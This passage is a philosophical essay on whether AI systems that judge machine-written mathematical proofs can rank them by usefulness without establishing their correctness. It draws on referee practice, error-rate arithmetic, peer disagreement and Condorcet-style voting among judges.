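Weatherall and Wolfson argue from mathematical practice against what philosophers call the Standard View, which the philosopher and logician Jeremy Avigad has defended in detail. On this view, an informal proof is correct if, with enough work, someone could turn it into a formal one. A referee who judges a proof correct is therefore in effect judging that a formal proof exists, even if the referee would never describe it that way. Defenders disagree about how close the two proofs must be. Yacin Hamami thinks the translation should be routine, while Avigad allows that it may involve filling gaps and correcting mistakes. Jody Azzouni holds that an informal proof serves to convince other mathematicians that a formal one exists, and he thinks this explains why they agree so widely about which proofs are correct.

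Weatherall and Wolfson ask instead what makes proofs do what mathematicians want them to do. They argue that formal correctness is not enough, and few people would disagree. A program that printed valid formal proofs by rote would mostly prove statements nobody had reason to care about, and its proofs might explain nothing. Avigad himself accepts that mathematicians value understanding and that some prominent computer-generated proofs supply little of it.

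It is much harder to show that formal correctness is not necessary. The obvious way would be to produce a proof that mathematicians accept and that no formal system can express. Weatherall and Wolfson don't try, because they doubt that anyone could. If a good argument didn't fit the existing systems, logicians would design a new system to express it. Weatherall and Wolfson instead defend three weaker claims.

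No single formal system sets the limit on which proofs are valued. Gerhard Gentzen's proof that ordinary arithmetic is free of contradiction relies on a principle that cannot be proved within arithmetic, and logicians value the proof anyway. Mathematicians also almost never settle a dispute about a proof by formalising it. They look for counterexamples and try the new method on problems they understand. This is less true than it used to be, since some AI-written results, such as the ten that OpenAI released in 2026, now come with a formal proof. Weatherall and Wolfson argue that some failed proofs have been worth as much to mathematics as many important successful ones, and of these claims, this one matters most for a judge of usefulness.

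### Whether the errors were useful

One of their cases is Henri Poincaré's *Analysis Situs* (1895), which launched algebraic topology but contained so many errors that he wrote five supplements to it. Along the way he asserted that any closed three-dimensional space with the same homology as a sphere must be a sphere. (Homology is, roughly, a count of the holes a space has in each dimension.) He later found a counterexample. Gluing each face of a solid dodecahedron to the opposite face, with a slight twist, produces a space that has the homology of a sphere but contains loops that won't shrink to a point. He then asked whether a space in which every loop does shrink to a point must be a sphere. This became the Poincaré conjecture, and work on it produced some of the most important topology of the next hundred years, including Perelman's proof.

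The other main case is Gottlob Frege's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. As his final volume was going to press, he received a letter from Russell showing that his axioms led to a contradiction. They implied that there is a set of all the sets that are not members of themselves. If that set is a member of itself, it isn't, and if it isn't, it is. Weatherall and Wolfson credit this failure with drawing leading mathematicians into the study of foundations, and they connect it to what Gödel and Alan Turing later proved about the limits of formal systems and computation.

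These examples leave it unclear whether the errors were useful or only their discovery was. Anyone who relied on Poincaré's claim before he refuted it could have mistaken the dodecahedral space for a sphere. Later mathematicians used the concept of homology, the counterexample and the new question, none of which is an error. Poincaré could have reached the same results by asking whether the claim was true instead of asserting it. The mistake itself may have provoked more effort than a question would have, but it is hard to credit it with more than that.

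Frege's case supports the same conclusion. Russell's discovery was the correct argument in his letter. Before the letter, the contradiction had already made Frege's system worthless as a reason to believe anything, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. His axioms could prove that 1 + 1 = 3 as well as that 1 + 1 = 2. But part of his work was sound. In the 1980s the philosopher Crispin Wright showed that arithmetic follows from one principle Frege had used, which says that two collections have the same number exactly when their members pair off. George Boolos then showed that this principle is consistent if the standard theory of arithmetic is.

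Weatherall and Wolfson would probably reply that this separates things that belong together, because they locate the value of proof in the whole process of making, attacking and repairing arguments, including the mistakes. They have a point, since a journal that rejected every paper containing a mistake would have rejected *Analysis Situs*. But the process only works if somebody finds the mistake. A judge that passed *Analysis Situs* as highly useful without noticing the false claim would have skipped the step that led to the conjecture.

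The chosen examples are also all errors that turned out well, and there is no count of errors that only wasted people's time. A judge therefore can't use these examples to decide what to do with a new proof that has a mistake in it.

Two cases they mention only briefly are better evidence for their view. People used calculus for about two centuries before anyone made it rigorous by modern standards. Mathematicians used to joke that the topologist Solomon Lefschetz never stated a false theorem or gave a correct proof. The conclusions in both cases were true, and a defective proof with a true conclusion can be useful before anyone repairs it. But people need some other reason to believe the conclusion before they can safely rely on it. Astronomers who used calculus, for example, could compare its predictions with their observations.

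### Correctness at the end of inquiry

Weatherall and Wolfson grant that belief in a theorem ultimately needs a correct argument, but they mean mathematical correctness, not formal correctness. Following Peirce, they define mathematical correctness as correctness at the end of inquiry, after indefinite scrutiny and in light of everything mathematicians later find out. They know of no central, widely credited result in which an error survived more than a century of active research.

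That record is reassuring about central results, but most AI-written proofs will never be central. Weatherall and Wolfson mention in a footnote that mathematicians might lose interest in a result and never find the error in it, but set the possibility aside. That outcome may be normal when a company releases 722 papers at once.

A judge also needs to reach a verdict long before inquiry ends. Formal checking can help with that even if Weatherall and Wolfson are right about its status. They compare formal logic to the mathematical models of strain that an engineer uses when designing a bridge. The engineer can use the models to find where the design may be weak, even though they don't hold the bridge up and are sometimes wrong. Avigad would give formal proof a more fundamental role than that. The two sides disagree about what explains a proof's success, but neither thinks that usefulness can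 replace correctness when someone wants to know whether a theorem is true.

### Useful mathematics that is not true

The philosopher Hartry Field made a more radical proposal in *Science Without Numbers* (1980). Field does not believe that numbers exist, so on his view it is false that there is a prime number between 10 and 12. He then has to explain why mathematics is so useful in science, and his explanation depends on a property called conservativeness.

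Let N be any set of statements that mention only physical things, and let A be any other such statement. A mathematical theory M is conservative if, whenever A follows from N and M together, A also follows from N alone.

For example, suppose a room has exactly three shelves, each shelf holds exactly two books, and no book is on more than one shelf. Anyone who knows that 3 × 2 = 6 can conclude that there are six books on the shelves. But all of this can be stated without numbers. "There are exactly two books" becomes "there is a book, and another book, and every book is one of these". From premises in this form, logic alone leads to the conclusion that there is a book, a different book, and so on up to six, and no others. The derivation is long, and arithmetic shortens it without adding any new fact about the books. A theory with the usual rules for counting in which 3 × 2 = 7 would not be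 conservative, because it would lead people to conclude that there is a seventh book, which the premises do not imply.

If Field is right, people can use mathematics without believing it, as they might use a convenient fiction. But Field also has to show that scientists could in principle state their theories without numbers. He does this for Newton's theory of gravity in *Science Without Numbers*, but critics doubt that anyone can do the same for quantum mechanics.

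Even if the whole programme succeeded, it would not help a judge that considers only usefulness. Conservativeness is a strict logical requirement. A contradictory theory such as Frege's fails it, because it implies every statement about books, including the false ones. Some consistent theories fail it too, such as arithmetic with the added claim that there are at least a million books. A good record of practical use can't establish that a theory is conservative, because the theory might give the right answer for every shelf anyone has counted and the wrong one for the next. Showing that a theory is conservative requires a proof, and the proof has to assume something. Every conservative theory is consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent theory rich enough for ordinary mathematics cannot prove its own consistency, so it can't prove its own conservativeness either.

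Field's account of why mathematics is useful also depends on correct proofs. He denies that the axioms of arithmetic are true, but he still needs people to reason correctly from them. Someone who multiplies wrongly when counting books will get the wrong total whether or not numbers exist.

### One wrong paper in a hundred

Even a small error rate may make an AI system's mathematics less useful. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, the number theorist Kontorovich (2025) considers a system that writes 100 research papers a day, of which 99 are correct and worthwhile and one contains a subtle error. He says he would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 papers to find the bad one, checking a paper may be nearly as hard as writing it, and he might still miss the error. He would rather have a system that produced ten papers a year, each with a formal proof of a statement he had read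 and understood, than one that produced 36,500 a year with an error in one of every 100.

A single wrong paper makes all 100 much less useful, because nobody knows which one is wrong and readers have to check them all. Kontorovich would still search the papers for ideas, but he would not treat their theorems as established.

Errors also accumulate when one result depends on others. Kontorovich makes this point about the steps of a single argument. If each of 1,000 steps has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the rest, the chance that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Likewise, if a theorem rests on 50 papers from his imagined system, and their errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are sound is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The table shows how this changes with the number of papers and the system's accuracy.

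| Papers the result rests on | 99% of papers correct | 99.9% correct | 99.99% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% | 98% |

Kontorovich thinks greater accuracy would not solve the problem, because any error rate above zero makes the tool unusable. The right-hand column suggests this is too strong. Human mathematicians also make mistakes, and they use one another's work all the time. About 6% of the papers in Tim Gehrunger's chart had a central claim that needed reworking. If the papers mathematicians cite were equally bad, and a theorem relied on 50 of them, there would be only about a 5% chance that none had such a fault. Mathematics doesn't seem to be nearly that unreliable, so the calculation must be leaving something out.

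It leaves out, among other things, that mathematicians can repair most errors. In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Tanswell and Berg discuss the classification of finite simple groups. Even the mathematicians who worked on its enormous proof believe it contains many errors. They trust the proof because they think every error is "fixable", meaning that experts could easily correct it without substantial new mathematics. The 61% is therefore the chance that none of the 50 papers needs a repair, and the chance that the final theorem is true could be much higher. But calling an error fixable is a judgement about correctness, which somebody who understands the proof has to make.

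The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful when all the papers come from one system. If the system tends to repeat a mistake, the faulty papers will cluster in the topics where that mistake arises. Because a theorem usually depends on papers about related topics, the chance that all 50 are sound would be higher than 61% in most areas, but lower in the areas where the system makes the mistake.

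In at least one area, people happily rely on a method that can be wrong. Tanswell and Berg mention the Miller–Rabin test, which uses randomly chosen numbers to check whether a large number is prime. A number that is not prime has at most a one in four chance of passing each round, so its chance of passing 50 rounds is at most one in 4⁵⁰, which is less than one in 10³⁰. Mathematicians don't accept a pass as a proof that the number is prime, but cryptographic software uses tests of this kind to choose the primes that protect people's messages. Users can tolerate the risk because someone has proved how small it is, but nobody has a comparable theorem about an AI system that writes papers.

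### When a judge needs to know about correctness

How much correctness matters to usefulness depends on what people lose by relying on a false result. Let p be the probability that a result is correct, g what someone gains by relying on it if it is correct, and l what they lose if it is wrong. Relying on the result without checking it is worthwhile on average when pg is greater than (1 − p)l, or equivalently when p is greater than l/(g + l).

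Suppose using a correct lemma would save a mathematician one month, and building on a false one would waste two years. Then l/(g + l) is 24/25, so the mathematician should rely on the lemma only if it has at least a 96% chance of being correct. A single paper from Kontorovich's system meets this threshold, which makes his refusal look too cautious. With the same stakes, a result that depends on 50 such papers all being correct falls far below the threshold unless there is some other reason to believe it.

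If usefulness replaces correctness as the criterion, a judge treats correctness only as a means to usefulness. It would still have to estimate the probability that a result is correct whenever people might rely on it. It can't base that estimate on how useful the result would be if it were true, because a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would score as highly on that measure as a correct one.

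The judge can largely ignore p when l is close to zero, as it is for questions and conjectures, which people know to be unproved. Weatherall and Wolfson quote the geometer Yuri Manin, who observed that mathematicians can write down good mathematics while its proofs are incomplete or missing. His examples include conjectures by André Weil that guided other people's research. A judge could sensibly rank such conjectures by the work they might inspire without knowing whether any of them was true. It could do the same with definitions, and with strategies that a mathematician will try out before believing anything. It could also ignore p for an answer that users can easily check, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

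For proofs that a checker has already accepted, p is close to one, at least for the formal statement, so the judge can concentrate on what people would do with the theorem. This is the ranking reading, and Russell's objection does not apply to it, because the judge no longer uses usefulness to decide whether the theorem is true.

The judge cannot ignore p when people will act on a result without checking it, as the patient with the pacemaker does, or a mathematician who cites a lemma from another field. The same is true when someone wants a question settled. A wrong answer to one of Erdős's problems doesn't settle any part of it, and may do harm by persuading other people to stop working on it.

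Understanding is a harder case. One reader of a flawed proof may learn a technique that works well elsewhere, as topologists did from Poincaré. Another may come away with a convincing but false idea of why the theorem holds, and understand the subject less well than before. Both might call the proof illuminating. A judge has to know where the proof goes wrong to predict which reader it will help.

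## How a mathematician judges a peer, and what carries over to machines

Journals already ask referees, usually mathematicians who work on similar problems, to find any errors in a proof and judge whether anyone would want the theorem. It helps to know what this job involves and why other people trust the result before asking whether an AI judge could do it for machine-written proofs.

### What a referee does

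A referee usually looks for a proof's main idea first and seldom checks every inference in turn. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2017), in *The “Artificial Mathematician” Objection*, say that mathematicians instead pick out the key moves, recognise patterns from other proofs, and learn from experience when to trust a step. Most of the close checking then goes into the steps where similar arguments tend to fail, such as applying a theorem from another paper under conditions that may not hold.

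Referees also try examples. Suppose a paper claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The formula gives primes for every n from 0 to 39, so trying a few small numbers would reveal no error. A referee who looked for where the formula was likely to fail would try n = 41, because 41 then divides every term. The result is 1,763, which is 41 × 43.

In the passage that Weatherall and Wolfson quote, Manin also says that mathematicians are more troubled when they can't tell what an author means than when they can't tell whether a claim is right. He thinks unclear meaning usually comes from a missing or inadequate definition, and that mistakes are fairly easy to find once the definitions are clear.

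A referee also relies on things outside the paper. An author who has been careful before will probably get less scrutiny on routine steps. The referee must also consider whether the journal's readers will want the theorem, which is already a judgement of usefulness. In *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied?*, the number theorist Harris (2021) lists four things that mathematicians value in a proof: its beauty, the understanding it gives, its influence and its validity. He says that validity is almost always routine for them, and that proof checkers are unlikely to help with the other three. Validity may be less routine for machine-written proofs, since the systems in First Proof made crucial mistakes in the tedious calculations that a referee is most tempted to skim.

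### Peers, experts and everyone else

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they are about equally well informed and equally good at reasoning about it. In a well-known example from David Christensen, two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One works out that each person owes $43 and the other gets $45. If they have been equally reliable in the past, neither has much reason to favour their own answer until they recalculate.

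The same reasoning applies to two judges of a proof. Suppose one judge is right with probability a and the other with probability b, whether the proof is correct or faulty, and their mistakes are independent. If one accepts the proof and the other rejects it, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the first judge is

a(1 − b) / [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)].

For peers, a equals b and the chance is one half. If the first judge is right 99% of the time and the second 90%, the chance rises to about 92%.

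Two copies of one AI model meet the definition of peers better than any two people do, because they have the same training and abilities. But they are likely to share errors, so they may agree when both are wrong, and a calculation that treats their errors as independent no longer applies. A human referee is valuable partly because they differ from the author, including in not having spent years becoming attached to the argument.

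Most people who rely on a theorem are not peers of the mathematician who proved it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between experts who disagree. The novice could try to settle the question directly or could assess how reliable each expert is. As *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains, Goldman chose the second approach because the experts' training gives them such an advantage on the question itself. He listed five grounds for trusting one expert over another:

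- the arguments the experts give
- agreement from other experts
- assessments by people qualified to judge experts, including formal credentials
- evidence about the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Someone who receives an AI judge's verdict on a 200-page machine-written proof is in the novice's position, but several of these grounds are weaker for an AI judge. A novice who can't follow an argument may still notice which expert has answers to the other's objections, but a language model can almost always produce an answer, and training on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing. Agreement among AI judges counts for less if they share errors. A model's test scores show only how it did on those tests, so they are weaker evidence than a doctorate, which shows that a person has worked on a hard problem for years. The same company may also have built both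 the producer and the judge, which gives it an interest in generous verdicts.

### Proof as a social process

Goldman's novice has to immediately decide whom to believe. Mathematicians often take much longer to decide whether to believe a theorem, and many people take part. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) is an influential account of this process. DeMillo and Lipton also wrote the 2026 polemic against the mass release of machine-written proofs.

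"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) calls a proof "a message" and describes how mathematicians come to trust one. A mathematician who thinks they have a proof explains it to colleagues, and if nobody finds it exciting or believable, a wise author reconsiders. Otherwise the author circulates a draft, then submits a polished version for refereeing. Once a journal publishes it, readers who believe it put it in their own terms, often producing a new version of the theorem or its proof. Other people then use the theorem in larger proofs, generalise it or connect it to other fields. If no contradictions appear, confidence grows. Carl Friedrich Gauss found at least half a dozen proofs of one law about square numbers, and by 1979 mathematicians knew more than fifty.

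This process can be slow. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, and nobody found the fatal flaw for eleven years. The process also leaves most theorems out. De Millo and colleagues cite Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians were publishing 200,000 theorems a year, most of which everyone else ignored. People check a theorem carefully only if it interests them. An AI judge that ranked proofs by usefulness would therefore influence which mistakes people found, because a false theorem near the bottom of the ranking might never get a second reader.

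The 1979 paper criticized formal verification of computer programs, meaning long mechanical proofs that a program does what its designers specified. De Millo and colleagues thought verification was bound to fail because nobody would want to read such a proof, explain it to a colleague or build on it, so people could only believe it blindly or not at all. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, recalls that when Harry Lewis was preparing an anthology of classic computer science papers, one of Lewis's colleagues objected to the 1979 paper as a polemical overreach. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, accepted that proof is social but denied that formal verification conflicts with its social nature, and they wanted verification to make collaboration easier.

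In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026), the proof came as 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean, and shortly after its release nobody had publicly said they had read it all. The Lean proof gave mathematicians a strong reason to believe the theorem before they had put the argument through any of the usual stages. That counts against De Millo and colleagues' claim that only a social process can make a proof believable.

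Their description of a proof as a message fits a related result much better. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had used machine assistance to make progress on the same problem, and Buckmaster explained their main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call. Gamburd says that publication used to be a way to announce a result, identify its contributors and show that somebody understood it, all at once. With a machine-written proof and a Lean certificate, people can announce a result that nobody understands.

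### Inspecting a proof and rebuilding it

Some of what a referee does carries over easily to machines. A machine can inspect the whole text of a proof, as a person can, and doesn't get bored partway through a long one. In a comment on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, Matthew Braham, who teaches ethics, compared his own grading of one exam question with Claude's on 49 scripts and concluded that Claude had done better. He had missed things, been lenient at some times and harsh at others, and favoured neat handwriting. This was one teacher's informal test of short answers, but a referee reading a long calculation is also likely to tire.

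Inspection can fail even when the readers are experts with strong reason to find a mistake. De Millo and colleagues describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find an error in the other's. Then a third group produced another proof, which supported the American result, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider its own proof.

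A reconstruction, meaning a fresh derivation of the result, changed people's minds. Referees do smaller reconstructions when they close the paper and try to prove a lemma themselves. Harris imagines asking ten experts to write out Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He thinks they would probably produce ten different versions, each leaving out some details, and that all ten could rightly be called Wiles's proof. Because people rebuild an argument in different ways, a mistake in one version is less likely to appear in all of them.

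A machine can rebuild arguments too, probably much faster than a referee, but whether its version is good evidence that a proof is correct depends on how it was made. If the judge has just read the producer's proof, it may repeat a faulty step in different words. It would be better to give the judge only the statement and ask for a proof by another method, though a judge with the same training as the producer might still make the same mistake.

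Giving this work to machines could also mean that fewer people understand each proof. Harris raises the possibility that once machines take over the painstaking part of refereeing, nobody but the author and the machine will need to understand the proof. Now, a referee who checks a proof properly usually ends up understanding a good deal of it. An AI judge could return the same verdict without any human referee gaining that understanding.

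### Track record and reputation

Machines could do better than people on track record, because theirs is easier to measure. Referees' reports are usually confidential, and hardly anyone goes back to score them. But researchers can give an AI judge hundreds of proofs that experts have already judged correct or faulty, and count its mistakes. If 1% of the proofs it passed were faulty, the chance that 300 in a row would all be sound is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if it passes 300 proofs and all are sound, that is fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1%. A referee who passed ten papers a year would need thirty years to pass 300.

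However, the record covers only one version of the judge and one kind of proof. Someone has to test the judge again when its developer updates it, and should also do so when the producer changes, because a new producer may make mistakes the judge has not been tested on.

A record of judging usefulness is much harder to build. As with Yau's theorem, the main uses may take years to appear, and an AI judge will probably be obsolete by then. Testing the judge on old papers doesn't fully solve the problem, because recent training text includes discussion of the ones that became important. Researchers would have to train a judge only on text from before the papers appeared.

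A mathematician who announces a false theorem may lose the respect of colleagues, and so has a reason to check it first. Referees have less to lose because they are usually anonymous, although the editor knows who they are. An AI judge has no career to protect. Its developer has a reputation, but a company that releases hundreds of papers at once loses much less from one bad paper than someone who publishes three a year.

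A developer could try to replace reputation with training that penalises wrong verdicts. But someone has to know that a verdict was wrong to penalise it, whereas the fear of embarrassment can make a person careful even about a step that nobody will ever check. Training might make a model equally careful about such steps, but people would then be trusting it because of its track record on tests.

### Objections that also apply to people

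The comparison so far treats the human referee as the standard. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove question this in a comic dialogue between an Ideal Mathematician and an Artificial Mathematician, a computer that wants to join the profession. They borrow the Ideal Mathematician from the mathematicians Philip Davis and Reuben Hersh.

The Ideal Mathematician first objects that a computer may have a bug, so its results are only probably right. The computer replies that people make mistakes too. She answers that peer review exists to catch them, but admits that reviewers don't catch them all. She then objects that the computer's reasoning is hidden. The computer replies that anyone may look at each step of its working, while nobody looks inside a reviewer's skull. She says that human proofs are usually easier to read. The computer says that some of its own are readable, and that she doesn't expel people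 from mathematics for writing papers that almost nobody else can follow.

One character falls back on understanding, arguing that people grasp what a proof means while a computer only follows rules. Another character, a Functionalist Epistemologist, asks how she would find out whether a job candidate understood a subject. She says she would ask questions, and admits she would doubt that someone with no mathematical abilities at all understood a proof. The Epistemologist concludes that people recognise understanding by what someone can do. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove accordingly define understanding a piece of mathematics as having the abilities that are considered appropriate and valuable for it in mathematical practice.

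The dialogue is a good reply to anyone who would disqualify a machine for a fault that referees share, but it doesn't show that the faults are equally serious. When the computer claims that human mathematics is just as fallible in a different way, the Ideal Mathematician replies that the difference is very large, and she may be right. Referees have learned from experience where people tend to go wrong. They have much less experience with machines, which may go wrong where people are reliable, and vice versa.

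People also keep an important role under this definition of understanding, because mathematical practice determines which abilities count. A machine that had all of these abilities today, including the ability to tell an important theorem from a trivial one, would still have to adapt as mathematicians' interests changed.

One of the objections in the dialogue has become weaker since 2017. The Ideal Mathematician says that real mathematical thought is informal, so nobody can automate it without first turning it into rigid rules. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove suggested that engineers might instead automate something like the brain's lower-level processes and let informal reasoning emerge from them. They expected such a machine to make human mistakes, such as pushing an analogy too far. Language models, though not copies of the brain, reason in ordinary mathematical prose without anyone having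 written down the rules, and they make mistakes of this kind.

### Whether the author matters

Even if a machine's abilities matched a person's, readers might still have a reason to care who wrote a proof. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that when an expert has written a text, that is evidence that its view deserves attention, which he calls evidence about evidence. In the passages Daily Nous reproduces, he grants that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But readers have limited time and often can't check the details, so they need some indication of what to read and how far to trust it.

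Schwitzgebel gives two main reasons for preferring a human author. He believes that human experts think better than language models and choose words more sensitively, perhaps without being aware of it. He also believes that writing a text takes more thought than approving a machine's, because a reader easily accepts a word that is only roughly right. The first reason depends on how good the models are, and it is already doubtful for parts of mathematics. The second would hold even if models improved, but it concerns people who put their names to machine-written text, so it is no reason to distrust a proof that openly comes from a machine and has passed a good check.

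A commenter called Meme describes what readers lose without this kind of evidence. Meme used to assume that a difficult passage by a human author would make sense after enough effort, but when Claude writes something difficult, Meme doesn't know whether it makes sense at all. A referee faces the same uncertainty about an obscure step in a machine-written proof.

Another commenter, Dale Miller, replies that publication in a leading journal is such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters who wrote the paper. A third, writing as Grumpy Logician, disagrees, because published papers vary a lot and the author has usually thought hardest about the subject. Who is right depends on how good the journal's judges are. Suppose 30% of experts' papers and 3% of machine-written papers are worth reading, and a judge approves 90% of the good ones. The table shows the chance that an approved paper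 is worth reading.

| Bad papers the judge approves | Expert author | Machine author |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 22% |
| 1% | 97% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 97% |

As Schwitzgebel says, authorship matters a great deal when the judge is poor, but it hardly matters when the judge is very good. Mathematics can come close to having a very good judge of correctness, because it has proof checkers. Nothing comparable exists for philosophy or for judging usefulness. Braham asks whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be worth reading because an AI had found it. The proof would clearly be worth reading, but people already knew they wanted that theorem, so they didn't need to know who wrote the proof to decide whether it was worth their time.

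### Whether machine text needs human readers

Weatherall and Wolfson argue that a machine-written proof contributes to mathematics only through what mathematicians do when they engage with it, and that the text itself is "essentially sterile". They think that even if nobody could tell the text from a mathematician's writing, it could at best prompt new ideas in a reader.

An anonymous reviewer objected that a well-written AI proof of a hard conjecture would be worth more to mathematics than the work of a genius who proved it and never told anyone, so what happens in somebody's mind can't be all that matters. Weatherall and Wolfson agree, because they consider mathematics a group activity. But they reply that the AI proof has value only insofar as it leads people to engage with it as they would with another mathematician's work.

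This reply makes machine text look less special than the word "sterile" suggests, because the genius's notebook is also sterile until somebody reads it. If both need readers, the claim doesn't show that a machine's proof is worth less than a person's once people have read them. But if one machine wrote proofs, another judged them useful, and nobody read or used any of the results, both the proofs and the verdict would be sterile on Weatherall and Wolfson's view.

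But their claim is about contributions to mathematics, and the pacemaker proof could help patients without contributing to mathematics. The argument leaves open whether a machine can predict what a proof will do for people.

### Who counts as a sample of the public

The remaining reason to trust a human referee is the one in premise 3 of the sceptical argument. A referee is one of the people mathematics serves, so a proof that teaches the referee something has already been useful to one person.

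Alan Turing thought that a machine could learn people's standards but would need their help. In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947* (Turing, 1947), a talk to the London Mathematical Society, he answered the objection that no machine can sort all the provable formulas of certain logical systems from the unprovable ones, whereas a mathematician can look for new methods. Turing asked for "fair play" for machines. People excuse the blunders a mathematician makes while trying out a new method, he said, so they should also let a machine be wrong occasionally. Mathematicians have also had years of training, so a machine should be allowed contact with people to "adapt itself to their standards". Turing suggested starting with chess, because an opponent's moves provide that contact automatically.

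Chess turned out to need less contact than Turing expected. The program AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, because the rules determine who has won. Gamburd describes a similar test for mathematics, proposed by the number theorist Peter Sarnak. Researchers would give a machine a famous conjecture by Srinivasa Ramanujan, but no outside data or theory, and ask whether the conjecture is true. Sarnak expects the machine to fail, because the known proof depends on theories that people built up over a long time. But the test makes sense, because the rules of logic could show that the machine had succeeded. No set of rules determines what people will find useful, so Turing's remark applies better to usefulness than to chess.

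Today's language models have had a great deal of contact with people through their training text, so a human referee may not be a better sample of the people a theorem serves than a model is. Suppose those people would rate the theorem's usefulness from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If one person's rating, picked at random, is used to estimate the average, the expected squared error is 2², or 4. A model whose estimates are always 1 point too high has a squared error of 1. The average rating of n people picked at random has an expected squared error of 4/n, so it takes more than four people to estimate the average more accurately than the model.

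Editors choose referees who know the subject, and specialists may value a result in their own field more highly than other people would. Asking ten specialists instead of one would reduce the effect of individual differences, but not of a bias they all share. A model trained on the writing of engineers, students and mathematicians from other fields might come closer to the average for everyone concerned.

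Training text is also an unfair sample of the public. Patients who benefit from a theorem don't write about it. Harris points out that mathematicians praise influence in the language of prize nominations and Wikipedia pages, and he worries that such judgements are self-perpetuating. A model could learn from this text to favour whatever people have already praised.

The model in the example does better than a single reader only because its error is small, and nobody could know that without asking people. A reader's own response counts as evidence without such a test, because the reader is one of the people the work is meant to serve. The premise is right that a machine's response is not a sample of what people find useful, but wrong if it implies that one reader's response is better evidence than a tested estimate. Much of a referee's report is also an estimate. When an editor asks whether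 other mathematicians will want a theorem, the referee has to predict what they will think, and there is as much reason to test that prediction as the machine's.

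## Whether judges can check one another without an independent standard

The easiest way to test an AI judge's prediction is to ask a second AI judge. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein described a similar test in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), in which someone unsure when a train leaves checks the time by picturing a page of the timetable. He writes that "justification consists in appealing to something independent", and that the imagined page can't confirm anything unless its accuracy can be tested. He compares relying on the imagined page to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true.

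The remark comes from a discussion of whether anyone could have a language that only they could understand. One of Wittgenstein's examples is a person who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain sensation returns. The person can't tell a correct entry from one that merely seems correct, so Wittgenstein thinks the word "correct" has no use here. Philosophers disagree about the details of this argument and even its intended conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*. The argument doesn't apply directly to AI judges, which write in ordinary language about theorems anyone can read, but the point about newspapers doesn't depend on it.

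Wittgenstein also describes how the diary could become informative. The writer discovers, using an instrument, that their blood pressure rises whenever they have the sensation. From then on, an "S" indicates a rise in blood pressure, which people can check.

Agreement between judges is evidence only to the extent that they are more likely to disagree when the first verdict is wrong. A second copy of a newspaper is no use as a check because it would contain the same story whether or not the story was true. Two people who each judge a proof by tossing a coin could easily disagree, but their agreement tells us nothing about the proof.

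Suppose a proof has a 50% chance of being correct, and a judge accepts 80% of correct proofs and 20% of faulty ones. If the judge accepts the proof, the odds that it is correct rise from 1:1 to 4:1. If a second judge with the same rates and independent errors also accepts it, the odds rise to 16:1. They stay at 4:1 if the second judge always gives the same verdict as the first.

### The coherentist reply

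Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with the rest of a person's beliefs. They would object that nobody can compare a judgement with the world without relying on other judgements. Someone who checks a newspaper by going to the scene has to trust their eyes, and someone who checks their eyes with a camera has to trust the camera. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared knowledge to a ship that its sailors must rebuild at sea because they can never put it into dry dock. If people have no independent standard for their own judgements, it seems unfair to demand one for AI judges.

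An independent standard has to be independent only of the verdicts being tested, not of all judgement. This helps to answer the worry that every standard needs another standard behind it. A newspaper with its own reporters can check a rival's stories even though it makes mistakes too, because its mistakes have different causes. People can stop checking when they have no particular reason for doubt, and start again if they find one.

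But coherentists have to explain why coherence is a sign of truth, since a good novel may fit together as well as a true history. Laurence BonJour, who defended coherentism in the 1980s, held that a set of beliefs is justified only if it keeps taking in observations, which people don't choose and which may not fit the beliefs they already hold. Similarly, Neurath's sailors can't leave their ship, but they can find the rotten planks by seeing where water comes in.

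Coherentists also use the philosopher C. I. Lewis's example of several unreliable witnesses who tell the same unlikely story. People have good reason to believe the story, because the witnesses would probably not all have invented it. Their agreement supports the story only if they haven't copied from one another and each is at least a little more likely to tell it when it is true. A panel of AI judges that received no observations and had all learned the same mistakes would not meet the coherentists' own conditions.

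### What a majority vote is worth

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a panel's majority answer to a yes-or-no question becomes more reliable as the panel grows, and approaches certainty, if the members' errors are independent and each member has the same chance, above one half, of being right.

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). The majority is right 89.6% of the time.

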